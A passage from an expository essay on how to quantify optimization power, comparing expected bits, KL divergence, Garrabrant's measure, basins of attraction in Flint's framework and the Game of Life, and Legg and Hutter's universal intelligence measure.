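There is an easy way to evaluate the integral. With natural logarithms in place of base-2 ones, the score of a single random draw follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Light bulbs that never age, and burn out at a constant average rate, have lifetimes with the same distribution. The best of *n* scores therefore behaves like the time until the last of *n* bulbs burns out. While all *n* are lit, the wait for the first failure averages 1/n. The survivors are as good as new, so the next wait averages 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes 1. The total is the *n*-th harmonic number, H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. *Fast Perfect $L_2$ Sampling* (2026), a paper on sampling algorithms, states the general theorem behind this argument, which goes back to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Dividing by ln 2 converts the answer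 to bits:

expected bits of best-of-n = H_n / ln 2

Researchers who work with language models usually report a different number for best-of-n, its KL divergence from the baseline. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. To calculate it, take the ratio between an outcome's probability under the system and its probability under the baseline, take the base-2 logarithm, and average over the outcomes the system produces. For best-of-n the ratio is n·u^(n−1), and the average of ln u for the best draw is −1/n. This gives

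KL divergence of best-of-n = log₂ n − (n − 1)/(n ln 2)

| Number of draws | Expected bits | KL divergence in bits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 2.65 | 2.23 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 8.56 | 2.27 |

A single draw is the baseline, so its KL divergence is zero, but it still has 1.44 expected bits, like any random draw. Both measures grow by about one bit each time the number of draws doubles, and the gap between them levels off at about 2.28 bits.

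Let *s* be the score in natural-log units and f(s) its density under the selector. The density under the baseline is e^(−s), so the KL divergence is the average of ln f(s) + s. Subtracting this from the average of *s* gives the gap, which is the average of −ln f(s), or the entropy of the score. The gap therefore measures how much the score varies from run to run. It widens at first because the best of many draws varies more than a single draw. The standard deviation is 1.85 bits for the best of 1,024 draws and 1.44 bits for one draw.

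The gap can be negative for a system with very consistent results. If a system always finishes in a narrow band just above the baseline median, and that band contains a thousandth of baseline outcomes, it has about 1 expected bit but a KL divergence of nearly 10 bits. The divergence is larger because the system changes the distribution a great deal without getting especially good results.

The same variation explains why runs of 1,024 draws average 10.83 bits, even though a 10-bit result suggests about 1,024 draws. The most likely score is about 10 bits, but lucky runs exceed it by more than unlucky runs fall short, which raises the average.

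Both formulas assume that ties never occur. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the KL formula is exact when rewards are continuous and each reward corresponds to a single answer. Several earlier papers had treated the formula as always exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a finite number of outcomes the formula is only an upper bound, which can exceed the true KL divergence by any amount.

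Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other, like the coin. Best-of-n gives the worse outcome only if all n draws do, which has probability 1/2^n. The true KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit. Expected bits equal 1 − 1/2^n, so they never exceed 1 either. In the eight-state world, 16 draws give 2.88 expected bits and a KL divergence of 2.42, where the formulas give 4.88 and 2.65. Beirami and colleagues explain that the KL formula works well when the selector is unlikely to draw the same outcome twice, which is often true of long answers from a language model.

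Going from 16 draws to 1,024 adds almost 6 expected bits, but the added utility depends on the baseline. If utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 7, the average result rises only from 6.59 to 6.99. If they follow a normal distribution, it rises from about 1.8 to about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. For baselines whose extreme rewards are about as rare as a normal distribution's, or rarer, Mroueh proves that the average gain can't exceed σ√(2·KL), whatever the training algorithm. Here σ measures the baseline's spread, and the KL divergence is in natural-log units. This limit applies only to the reward used to pick the winner, which can keep rising after the results stop improving by the designers' own standards.

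### Possible repairs

Subtracting the random-draw score correctly gives the baseline a score of zero. In the eight-state world, this lowers every system's score by 1.09 bits, so their order stays the same. Always reaching X6 still scores less than the gamble between X7 and X0, and always reaching X4 now scores −0.09, which wrongly suggests that the system did harm.

A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* contains the ingredients of a subtler correction modelled on the definition of KL divergence. The scorer calculates the expected bits a second time, using the system's own distribution as the baseline, and subtracts the result. Random draws again score zero. The gamble between X7 and X0 loses 0.36 bits and falls to 1.74, while a certain X6 keeps its 2 bits and so ranks higher. But the correction also penalizes harmless variation. A system that always ends in X0 scores 0, while one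 that ends in X0 half the time and X1 the other half scores −0.40, even though it never does worse than the first system and does better half the time.

Another reader of MacDermott's post suggests averaging first and converting to bits afterwards. The scorer calculates the system's expected utility, then how often the baseline does at least that well. The gamble has an expected utility of 4.9, which only X5, X6 and X7 exceed, so it scores 1.42 bits, below the 2 bits for a certain X6. But on the coin task, where success is worth 1 and failure 0, this method gives a full bit to any agent that ever succeeds. An agent that prevents heads 1% of the time has an expected utility of 0.01, and the baseline does at least that well only when it succeeds, which is half the time.

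A scorer who has utilities can also use a measure other than bits. One proposal in the same discussion is to count how many baseline standard deviations the system adds to expected utility. Another, for utilities with an upper limit, is to use a scale from 0 at the baseline average to 1 at the maximum. Both rank systems by expected utility, and a few natural requirements rule out nearly all alternatives. A comment on *mathematical measures of optimization power* applies the standard-deviation idea to an agent's options, comparing the one it chose with the average of all its options.

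Reporting a percentile instead of the average doesn't require utilities. The median is a poor choice because it doesn't reflect anything that happens in fewer than half the runs. The gamble between X7 and X0 has a median of 3 bits, higher than its average. A low percentile is stricter. The tenth percentile, for example, is the highest score that a system reaches or exceeds in at least 90% of runs, and it is zero for the gamble.

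| System | Expected utility | Expected bits | Standard deviations above baseline | Tenth percentile in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 3.5 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Always X4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1 |
| X7 with probability 0.7, otherwise X0 | 4.9 | 2.10 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Even chance of X4 or X7 | 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Always X6 | 6 | 2.00 | 1.09 | 2 |

The tenth percentile is the score of one outcome, so the spacing of the utilities can't affect it. But tenth percentiles don't add across tasks. Suppose a system reaches X7 in 92% of runs and X0 in the rest. Its tenth percentile is 3 bits for one run and still 3 bits, rather than 6, for two independent runs together, because the chance that both succeed is only 85%. The tenth percentile also doesn't depend on how bad the worst tenth of runs are, so a failure rate of 9% gives the same score as a failure rate of zero.

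The scorer can give credit for eliminating rare failures by putting the failure rate on a logarithmic scale. Engineers do this by counting nines. As *nines and sigmas* (2019) explains, a system with *n* nines of availability fails with probability 10^(−n), so 99.999% is five nines. On this scale, the coin agent's improvement from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles its score from two nines to four. According to *New Paper*, a 2026 announcement of research on the reliability of AI agents, autonomous high-stakes work needs three to five nines of accuracy before users can stop worrying about how predictable the remaining errors are.

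Nines don't measure how hard the task was, since a system can score five nines by doing something that nearly always happens anyway. Log odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *upper bounds on tolerable risk* uses them to compare safety standards across fields. To account for the baseline, the scorer can subtract its log odds from the system's. For the task that the baseline completes once in 1,024 tries, an agent with a 50% success rate gains about 10 bits of log odds, and one with a 99.9% success rate gains about 20. The same agents score 5 and 9.99 expected bits.

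To compute log odds, the scorer must decide which outcomes count as successes, and the score can depend heavily on that choice. In the eight-state world, a system that always reaches X6 has infinite log odds if X6 counts as a success, because it never fails. If only X7 counts, it always fails, and its log odds are minus infinity.

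## Scoring a whole distribution or a policy

Expected bits are an average of scores given to individual outcomes, but tenth percentiles can't be computed this way. In the eight-state world, a system that always reaches X7 has a tenth percentile of 3 bits, and one that always reaches X0 has a tenth percentile of 0. The gamble that reaches X7 with probability 0.7 and X0 otherwise mixes these two systems. Averaging their tenth percentiles with the same weights gives 2.1 bits, but the gamble's tenth percentile is 0.

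A measure is convex-linear if the score of a mixture always equals the mixture of the scores. If a system behaves like P with probability λ and like Q the rest of the time, convex-linearity requires

score(λP + (1 − λ)Q) = λ · score(P) + (1 − λ) · score(Q)

Every distribution over outcomes is a mixture of certainties. The gamble, for example, is 70% "certainly X7" and 30% "certainly X0". A score is therefore convex-linear exactly when it is a probability-weighted average of outcome scores.

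*Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to MacDermott's post, treats this property as desirable because it holds in information theory, where the entropy of a random variable is the average information content of its outcomes. The property also lets a scorer score runs one at a time and take the mean.

However, on a task that can only succeed or fail, every convex-linear score is a linear function of the success rate. Eliminating rare failures therefore adds very little to expected bits, and no other choice of outcome scores would fix that.

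### Six requirements

*Optimisation Measures* looks for a function of three things: the baseline, the distribution that a system produces, and a utility function. It lists six formal requirements:

1. **Continuity.** A small enough change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
2. **Invariance under scaling.** Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
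3. **Invariance under translation.** Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** A system whose expected utility equals the baseline's scores zero.
5. **Strict monotonicity.** Of two systems, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. **Convex-linearity.**

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, as Shannon's information led to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about probability directly. A measure that only restates expected utility would fail this requirement.

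### Why only expected utility is left

The post proves that expected utility, with its zero point and unit fixed in some way, is the only measure that meets the six formal requirements. The proof is easy to follow in the eight-state world.

By convex-linearity, the score is an average of outcome scores, so the only question is what those scores are. Compare a certain X6 with a gamble that gives X7 with probability *q* and X0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected utility when *q* is above 6/7 and the lower one when *q* is below 6/7. By strict monotonicity, its score must switch from below to above that of X6 at the same point. The score changes smoothly with *q*, so the two must be equal at 6/7:

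score(X6) = 6/7 · score(X7) + 1/7 · score(X0)

The same argument puts X5 five sevenths of the way from X0 to X7, X4 four sevenths of the way, and so on. Plotted against utility, the outcome scores therefore form a straight line. This is a case of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which implies that two utility functions that rank all gambles identically can differ only in zero point and unit.

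Under the fourth requirement, the baseline must score zero. Its expected utility is 3.5, so the score of Xi is c · (i − 3.5) for some positive number *c*. Getting X6 for certain scores 2.5c, and the gamble with a 0.7 chance of X7 scores 1.4c.

Only *c* remains, and the invariance requirements require it to halve when all the utilities double. We can satisfy this by dividing by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes, such as X7 and X0, or by the baseline's standard deviation, if that is not zero. Both methods produce rescaled expected utility.

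The formal requirements are therefore consistent, and the impossibility arises only when the informal seventh requirement is added. According to the post, a subtler rule for *c* might still turn out to be interesting, but the result is moderately strong evidence against finding one.

### Which requirements earlier proposals fail

Expected bits satisfy both invariance requirements, because they use only the ranking, and they are convex-linear by construction. They fail the other three:

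- They aren't continuous. If the utility of X5 rises gradually from 5 to 6, a certain X6 keeps its 2 bits until X5 draws level. At that moment X5 counts as "at least as good", and the score drops to 1.42 bits.
- They don't give zero for unchanged expected utility, since a random draw scores 1.09 bits.
- They aren't strictly monotonic, since the 0.7 gamble outscores a certain X6.

MacDermott had tried to make Yudkowsky's score sensitive to utilities. The scorer measures each state's utility relative to the worst state, then finds the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from states at least as good as the one achieved. For X6 the share is (6 + 7)/28, which gives 1.11 bits. For X7 it is 7/28, which gives 2 bits. The 0.7 gamble then averages 1.4 bits, still higher than getting X6 with certainty, so this version fails the same three requirements.

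The score also changes when the scorer adds an outcome that never happens. Adding a catastrophe that has a utility of −1,000 and zero probability with or without the system raises the score for X6 from 1.11 bits to almost 2. *Optimisation Measures* claims that a bad enough outcome can make the score arbitrarily small, but by the paper's own formula the score approaches the ordinary outcome score, because every real state is then about equally far above the worst one. The objection holds either way, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

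A third proposal adapts *mathematical measures of optimization power* by dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline's expected utility. The only criterion this measure fails is invariance under translation. Getting X6 with certainty scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, but adding 100 to every utility lowers the score to 0.02.

### Difficulty and desirability

One reader of *Optimisation Measures* questioned the fourth and fifth requirements, which tie the score to expected utility. Someone who wants to maximize income could take a menial job, or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under strict monotonicity. The reader saw no reason to assume that the robbery takes less optimization.

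The reply accepts that it would be reasonable to measure how difficult something is to achieve, and that these two requirements could probably be dropped, given an argument about what to measure instead. But it offers two reasons to keep them. First, people may want to give credit only for useful optimization, and a robbery that the robber doesn't enjoy and that pays badly isn't very impressive, however hard it was. Second, desirability is some evidence of how many options a person had, because people try to get what they want rather than to do what is difficult.

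I think the first reason is the better one. The objection also applies to Yudkowsky's original score. That score never gives the robbery more bits than the job, because any outcome that pays at least as well as the job also pays at least as well as the robbery. Crediting the robbery for difficulty alone would require a measure that ignores preferences, such as the plain KL divergence from the baseline. That measure gives 3 bits to any system that always ends in the same one of the eight states, including X0.

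### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. *Optimisation Measures* presents his measure, which starts by measuring how much a system disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that would achieve at least the same expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that doesn't count as optimization. The post uses KL divergence to measure disturbance but allows other choices.

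To score a guaranteed X6, the scorer considers every distribution over the eight states with an expected utility of at least 6 and finds the one closest to the baseline. The scorer measures closeness by KL divergence, averaging over the new distribution as before. The closest distribution multiplies each state's baseline probability by a constant factor for each step up the ranking. For an average of 6, the factor is about 1.97, which gives X7 a probability of 0.49, X6 0.25, X5 0.13, and so on down to 0.004 for X0. This distribution is 1.01 bits from the baseline, so a guaranteed X6 scores 1.01 bits.

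The 0.7 gamble has an expected utility of only 4.9. A factor of 1.34 per step is enough to reach that, and the resulting distribution is 0.28 bits from the baseline.

| System | Expected utility | Expected bits | KL divergence from baseline | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 3.5 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Always X4 | 4 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.03 |
| X7 with probability 0.7, otherwise X0 | 4.9 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 0.28 |
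| Even chance of X4 or X7 | 5.5 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Always X6 | 6 | 2.00 | 3 | 1.01 |
| Always X7 | 7 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 |

Expected bits rank the gamble above getting X6 for certain, but Garrabrant's measure ranks it below. This is because the only thing the measure uses about a system is its expected utility, so on any one task it ranks systems exactly as expected utility does. Unlike expected utility, it has a unit that doesn't depend on how the utilities are scaled, and the gaps between its scores are different.

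The same gain in expected utility adds more bits near the top of the scale. Raising expected utility from 3.5 to 6 adds 1.01 bits, and raising it from 6 to 7 adds another 1.99. A system that reaches X7 in 99% of runs and X0 in the rest scores 2.63 bits, so eliminating its remaining failures adds 0.37 bits. Under expected bits, the same improvement would add only 0.03. A system with an even chance of X7 or X0 scores zero because its expected utility is no better than the baseline's.

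*Optimisation Measures* writes the KL divergence the other way round, averaging over the baseline instead of the new distribution. In the eight-state world this barely changes the two main results: reaching X6 with certainty scores 1.07 bits, and the gamble still scores 0.28. But always reaching X7 now scores infinity, because the baseline gives positive probability to states that the system never produces.

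In the earlier coin task, an agent that prevents heads 99% of the time scores 0.92 bits if the average is over the new distribution, and one that prevents heads 99.99% of the time scores just under 1 bit. If the average is over the baseline, they score 2.33 and 5.64 bits, and each additional nine of reliability adds about 1.66 bits. A scorer who cares about rare failures should prefer averaging over the baseline, as the post does.

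The measure described so far gives zero to anything worse than the baseline. The post instead scores these cases as minus the least disturbance needed to get back to the baseline's expected utility. A system that always ends in X0 scores −1 bit in the post's direction, because the smallest repair is to replace X0 with X7 half the time. *Optimisation Measures* notes that this suits accidental damage. For deliberate sabotage, the natural score is minus the least disturbance from the baseline that would do at least as much harm. With the average over the new distribution, a system that always ends in X0 then scores −3 bits, the negative of the score for always reaching X7.

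Without convex-linearity, the score of the whole distribution is no longer an average of scores for individual outcomes. The post compares this to having entropy without information content. A weaker property still holds, which is that switching at random between systems at least as good as the baseline never scores higher than the average of their scores.

The post leaves open how a measure should treat a sequence of tasks. Suppose total utility is the sum over two independent eight-state tasks. A system that always reaches X6 in both scores 2.01 bits, twice its score for one. If it instead takes the 0.7 gamble in the second task, its combined score is 1.14 bits, less than the 1.29-bit sum of its separate scores, because the smallest disturbance that achieves the same total utility would divide the improvement evenly between the tasks.

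### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) gives another way to get bits from utilities. An efficient code uses −log₂ *q* bits to describe a state to which a model assigns probability *q*, so likelier states have shorter descriptions. Suppose a model assigns a high probability to a plot of land having a house on it. A pile of lumber there then takes more bits to describe than a finished house, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

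The scorer turns a utility function into such a model by giving each state a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. In the eight-state world, Xi gets probability 2^i/255, so its description takes 7.99 − i bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length.

The expected length is the cross-entropy between the system's distribution and the model, which equals the entropy of the system's outcomes plus the system's KL divergence from the model. These are 0.88 and 2.21 bits for the 0.7 gamble, and 0 and 1.99 bits for X6 with certainty. Wentworth interprets the two terms as the goals of making the world predictable and making it look like the model. If the entropy can't change, only the second goal remains.

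The equivalence holds, but it doesn't provide a measure of optimization. Descriptions average 4.49 bits under the baseline and 1.99 bits for a system that always reaches X6. The saving of 2.5 bits equals the gain in expected utility, so, as MacDermott points out, it changes with the scale of the utilities. If all the utilities double, the preferences stay the same but the system saves 5 bits. This happens because every utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for each positive scale factor, as Wentworth had noted.

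A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems may have a natural scale, because they choose better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. Someone asked in reply where the scale would come from. One answer, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, is to fit it to the system's behaviour.

The method predicts a policy's actions by assuming that it chooses each one with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility. A β of zero means choosing at random, and a large positive β means nearly always choosing the best action. The score is how much better the predictions are than random guesses, using the β that predicts best. In the cheese example, the best fit for a mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time is β = ln 2. That mouse scores 0.19 in natural-log units (0.28 bits), while a mouse that always approaches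 the cheese scores 0.69 (1 bit).

If the utilities double, the best β halves, and the predictions and the score stay the same. Fixing β at 1 would make the score depend on the scale of the utilities again. The average log probability of the perfect mouse's moves would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so the mouse would seem more strongly directed at the same cheese.

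For a single decision, the fitted score equals Garrabrant's measure with random action as the baseline, provided the policy does at least as well as random. The best-fitting model is the policy that departs least from random choice among those with the same expected utility. The two measures differ for policies that do worse than random. For example, a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always goes to it, so its fitted score is also 1 bit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the score negative for such policies if a positive one seems wrong.

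### Ranking a policy among other policies

Yudkowsky's measure for plans, from the sixth point in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives policies a score of the same form as the outcome score:

policy score = −log₂ (probability that a random policy has at least this expected utility)

Kosoy and Appel (2021) give a formal version in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They score an agent's program by minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from a baseline mixture has an expected loss at least as low as that of the policy the program implements. Loss plays the role of negative utility. Their agents can hold a set of probability distributions instead of one, in which case the expected loss is the highest given by any distribution in the set.

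Scoring a policy by its average result removes credit for a lucky outcome. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and today it is on the left. A mouse that follows the smell and a mouse that always turns left both find it, and both get an outcome score of 1 bit against random movement. For the policy score, suppose that a random policy is equally likely to be any of four rules: approach the cheese, avoid it, always turn left, or always turn right. Approaching the cheese does better on average than the other three rules, so only one of the four does at least that well, and it scores 2 bits. Three of the four do at least as well as always turning left, so that rule scores 0.42 bits, whether or not the mouse found the cheese today.

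The lottery winner loses credit too, since the 24 bits for winning no longer count. If a random policy is equally likely to buy a ticket or not, and the ticket is a bad bet, then buying it scores 0 bits and not buying it scores 1.

Luck can still affect which policy a system has. A mouse that got the rule "approach the cheese" at random scores 2 bits, just like a mouse that learned it. This doesn't matter for predicting tomorrow's result, because the rule will work just as well tomorrow.

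However, the scorer needs a prior over policies, and the score can depend heavily on it. With the four rules above, a mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time also scores 2 bits, because only the perfect rule does at least as well. Being more reliable would not raise its score. Suppose instead that a random policy has two separate probabilities of approaching the cheese, one for each side, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The 80% mouse then scores 3.64 bits, each halving of its failure rate adds 2 bits, and a perfect mouse's score is infinite.

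Padding can also raise the policy score, as it did the outcome score. If the random policy has separate probabilities for each day of the week, there are 14 situations instead of two. Once the failure rate is below one in 14, each further halving of that rate adds 14 bits, even though the mouse behaves as before.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to policies that short programs can produce. If each extra bit of program length halves the weight, the score can't be much higher than the length of the shortest program that does at least as well. Printing ten million alternating binary digits, which scored 9,999,999 bits as an outcome, scores about as many bits under this prior as there are in a few lines of code. This result is consistent with the critics' view that the task was easy, though the exact score depends on the programming language.

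The scorer also needs to know each policy's probable consequences. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows the scorer to learn them either by knowing more about the world than the system does or by measuring the results repeatedly. If the scorer relies on a model, the model's mistakes affect the score. If the scorer uses the same simulation that the first autopilot searches, the autopilot scores about as many bits as its search could give it. A scorer whose model includes the bay's real winds would find that many simpler policies, including the second autopilot's, do better on average.

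## Choosing which starting conditions and environments to vary

Anyone who scores a policy by its average result has to decide which situations to include in the average. Claims about reliability depend on the same decision, because a system is reliable only across some range of conditions. For the boat, four kinds of condition can vary. Gusts can differ by chance between runs that start identically. The boat can start from another part of the bay. A ferry's wake can push it off course halfway across. The boat can also sail in a different bay, with other currents and rocks.

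Success in one of these respects doesn't guarantee success in the others. The second autopilot copes with gusts, new starting points and wakes because it keeps correcting its course towards the buoy. But it always steers straight at the buoy, so it runs aground every time in a bay with an island in the way.

Varying the starting state also tests some disturbances. If a wake pushes the boat to a place where it could have started, the rest of the run is like a new run from there. A boat that succeeds from every starting point will therefore recover from any single push that leaves it inside the bay. A series of pushes is a harder test, because a wake every minute could drive the boat back faster than it advances.

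### Basins and targets

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also keep heading there when something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the estimate *x* = 1 and adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. At each step the program computes the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from *x*. It stops when the slope is almost zero. If someone overwrites the estimate with 5 while the program is running, later steps bring it back down to 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

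Flint puts every number the computer can store in the basin, but the real basin is smaller. If the program starts at −1, it goes to −1.41421, which also gives 2 when squared. If it starts at 0, it stops immediately because the slope there is zero. If it starts above about 22.4, each step overshoots, and the estimate swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. A few successful interruptions with modest numbers would not have revealed these failures.

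A ball in a valley also meets the definition. If someone pushes it partway up the slope, it will still come to rest at the bottom, unless a wall blocks its path. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the wall, so Flint considers this system more robust and says it optimizes more strongly.

However, the robot also adds new ways to fail, as Flint points out. Cutting one wire could disable it, and flipping one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. The ball on its own has no such weak points. Adding the robot makes the system more reliable if the scorer varies the obstacles, but less reliable if the scorer varies the robot's wiring. Flint suggests measuring robustness by the number of dimensions along which a system can absorb disturbances and the size of those disturbances, but these measures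 don't determine how to compare an obstacle such as a wall with damage such as a cut wire.

### Dependable but unimpressive

The ball in the valley scores very high on Flint's test of robustness. It scores poorly on Yudkowsky's test, which measures how improbable the final configuration is, because anyone who can see the valley expects the ball to end up at the bottom.

*Draft*, an unfinished introduction to optimization, similarly compares a crater and a rocket on a distant planet. Space probes that land in the crater roll to the bottom almost regardless of how they are built. The rocket, which carries rock samples back to Earth, works only if its parts are arranged very precisely, but its result is much more impressive. The crater's score depends on what the observer knows. Someone who can't see through the planet's clouds would expect a probe to stay roughly where it landed, and would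 be surprised to find many gathered in one place.

*Defining optimization* accepts that such simple systems are optimizers, but says the more interesting optimizers are of a different kind. This is reasonable for a definition, but a measure of optimization strength also has to quantify the difference between the ball and the rocket, which dependability alone can't do.

The size of the target relative to the basin matters too. The researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules inside the bottle. Flint replies that the target set, all arrangements with the water inside, is the same as the basin, because the cap doesn't bring in water from outside. Flint similarly considers the whole universe an extremely weak optimizing system at best, because nearly all possible configurations are already close to the maximum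 disorder it tends towards.

This suggests a score that uses both sizes:

log₂ (size of basin / size of target set)

This measure equals the outcome score for reaching the target set when the baseline is a random state from the basin, and it is zero for the bottle cap.

Two systems can have the same ratio of basin size to target size but differ in precision and reliability. Suppose that runs in the eight-state world can start in any of the eight states. One system goes to X7 if it starts in X4 or above, and otherwise stays where it is. Its basin has four states and its target set has one, so it scores 2 bits. Another system ends in X6 or X7 from every start. Its basin has eight states and its target set has two, so it also scores 2 bits. The first system is more precise, but it fails from half of the starts, while the second never fails. Reporting the sizes of both the basin and the target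 set preserves this difference.

Counting states also brings back the padding problem. A program that sets a 64-bit variable to zero reaches one target state from 2^64 starting states, so it scores 64 bits for a single trivial instruction. Weighting the states by how often they occur helps here, as it did with the printer. With this weighting, the program scores less than one bit if the variable is already 0 more than half the time.

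A system that only preserves something also scores zero on this ratio. For example, a robot might guard a chess position by fending off cats and children, but never restore the pieces once they move. Its target set is as large as its basin, so it scores zero, like the bottle cap. Comparison with a baseline would raise the robot's score, because without it the pieces would soon be on the floor, but would also raise the bottle cap's, because an open bottle would spill. The robot differs from the bottle cap in the variety of disturbances it can handle, which the sizes of the target set and basin don't measure.

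### Working out a basin exactly

Nobody can list all the configurations of a real valley, but in Conway's Game of Life this kind of analysis is possible. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules involve no randomness, so the starting board determines everything that follows.

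In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar apply Flint's terms to the game. The agent is a pattern of live cells, the context is the rest of the board, and the target is a set of board states. A pattern is robust for a target within a set of contexts if the game eventually reaches the target from every one of them. The pattern's basin for that target is the largest such set. The scorer can also fix the contexts and look for the smallest target that the game always reaches from them.

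Krakovna and Kumar's main example is the eater, a pattern that destroys gliders, which are small patterns that travel diagonally across the board. The contexts are boards where gliders approach the eater from the right direction, and the target is a single board with only the eater on it. They compare the eater to the ball in a valley. They also describe a hypothetical mobile eater that searches for other patterns to consume, which would be the equivalent of adding a robot.

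In this setting, many disturbances are part of the starting state. For example, a glider that will hit the pattern after a thousand steps is on the board at the beginning. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* calls these embedded perturbations. Its definition doesn't cover changes made to cells from outside the game.

The block, a square of four live cells, is simple enough to analyse by hand. It never changes if nothing disturbs it. The table shows what happens when someone flips one cell in the 4 × 4 area centred on the block, with the rest of the board empty.

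| Cell flipped | Number of such cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the block's own cells | 4 | The block repairs itself in one step |
| A cell touching one of its sides | 8 | The block disappears in four steps |
| A cell touching only a corner | 4 | A different stable pattern forms |

Five of the 17 starting boards, including the undisturbed block, lead to the block alone. Krakovna and Kumar liken the block to a bottle cap and don't count it as an optimizing system. That judgment is fair overall, but the block has a small basin, and a scorer who tested only single-cell removals would call it perfectly reliable.

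They also withdrew the empty board as an example of an optimizing system. It had seemed to qualify because a few stray live cells on an empty board soon die. But stray cells also die in the empty parts of any finite pattern's board, so every finite pattern would qualify. Measured against a baseline without the pattern, the cells would have died anyway, so their deaths are not evidence that the pattern optimizes.

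Even in the Game of Life, Krakovna and Kumar don't settle on a way to measure the sizes of the two sets. Counting contexts often gives infinity because the board is infinite, so they consider counting live cells or using the length of the shortest program that describes a set.

### Averaging over every environment

The rules of the Game of Life never change, and neither does gravity in the valley. Legg and Hutter's measure, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), varies the environment itself. It gives an agent with policy π the score

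Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program.

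There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They use a game to show why the score shouldn't depend on one success. A stranger points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Answering "yes" wins the note, but anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth gets shot. A dim player who hasn't noticed that "yes" wins money may say "no" to the thirteenth and survive by luck. Noticing such patterns still usually raises a player's average score across many environments.

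Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because chess, which it plays superbly, has a small weight, and it fails in nearly every other environment. A simple learner that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well ranks above it. This ranking is appropriate for measuring general ability but not for choosing a chess opponent.

The weights assigned to environments can largely determine how agents rank. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an environment where one first action leads to full reward forever and another leads to none. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, agents that make the right first choice score at least 0.999 and agents that make the wrong one score at most 0.001, whatever they do in the other environments.

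Legg and Hutter's formula seems to prevent this by tying the weights to program length, but program length depends on the programming language, or reference machine. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program. *Universal Intelligence* says that this number is small for reasonable machines, while *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that it is as large as a program that translates between the two machines. Even a few extra bits matter, because each one halves an environment's weight. Moving 99.9% of the weight to one environment divides the weights of the others by a thousand, as would making their programs about ten bits longer.

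Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. Another reference machine puts AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest under the original weights, near the bottom. They conclude that the measure is subjective unless someone finds a natural reference machine, and report that the most notable attempt to find one failed.

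Even if contrived machines were excluded, the preference for simplicity would still need justification. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging decisions across many environments, but know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. This objection is strong when the score is supposed to predict how an agent will perform in the world. For example, a score meant to predict sailing performance should weight bays by how often boats cross them rather than by the length of the shortest program that describes them.

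### A sampled version

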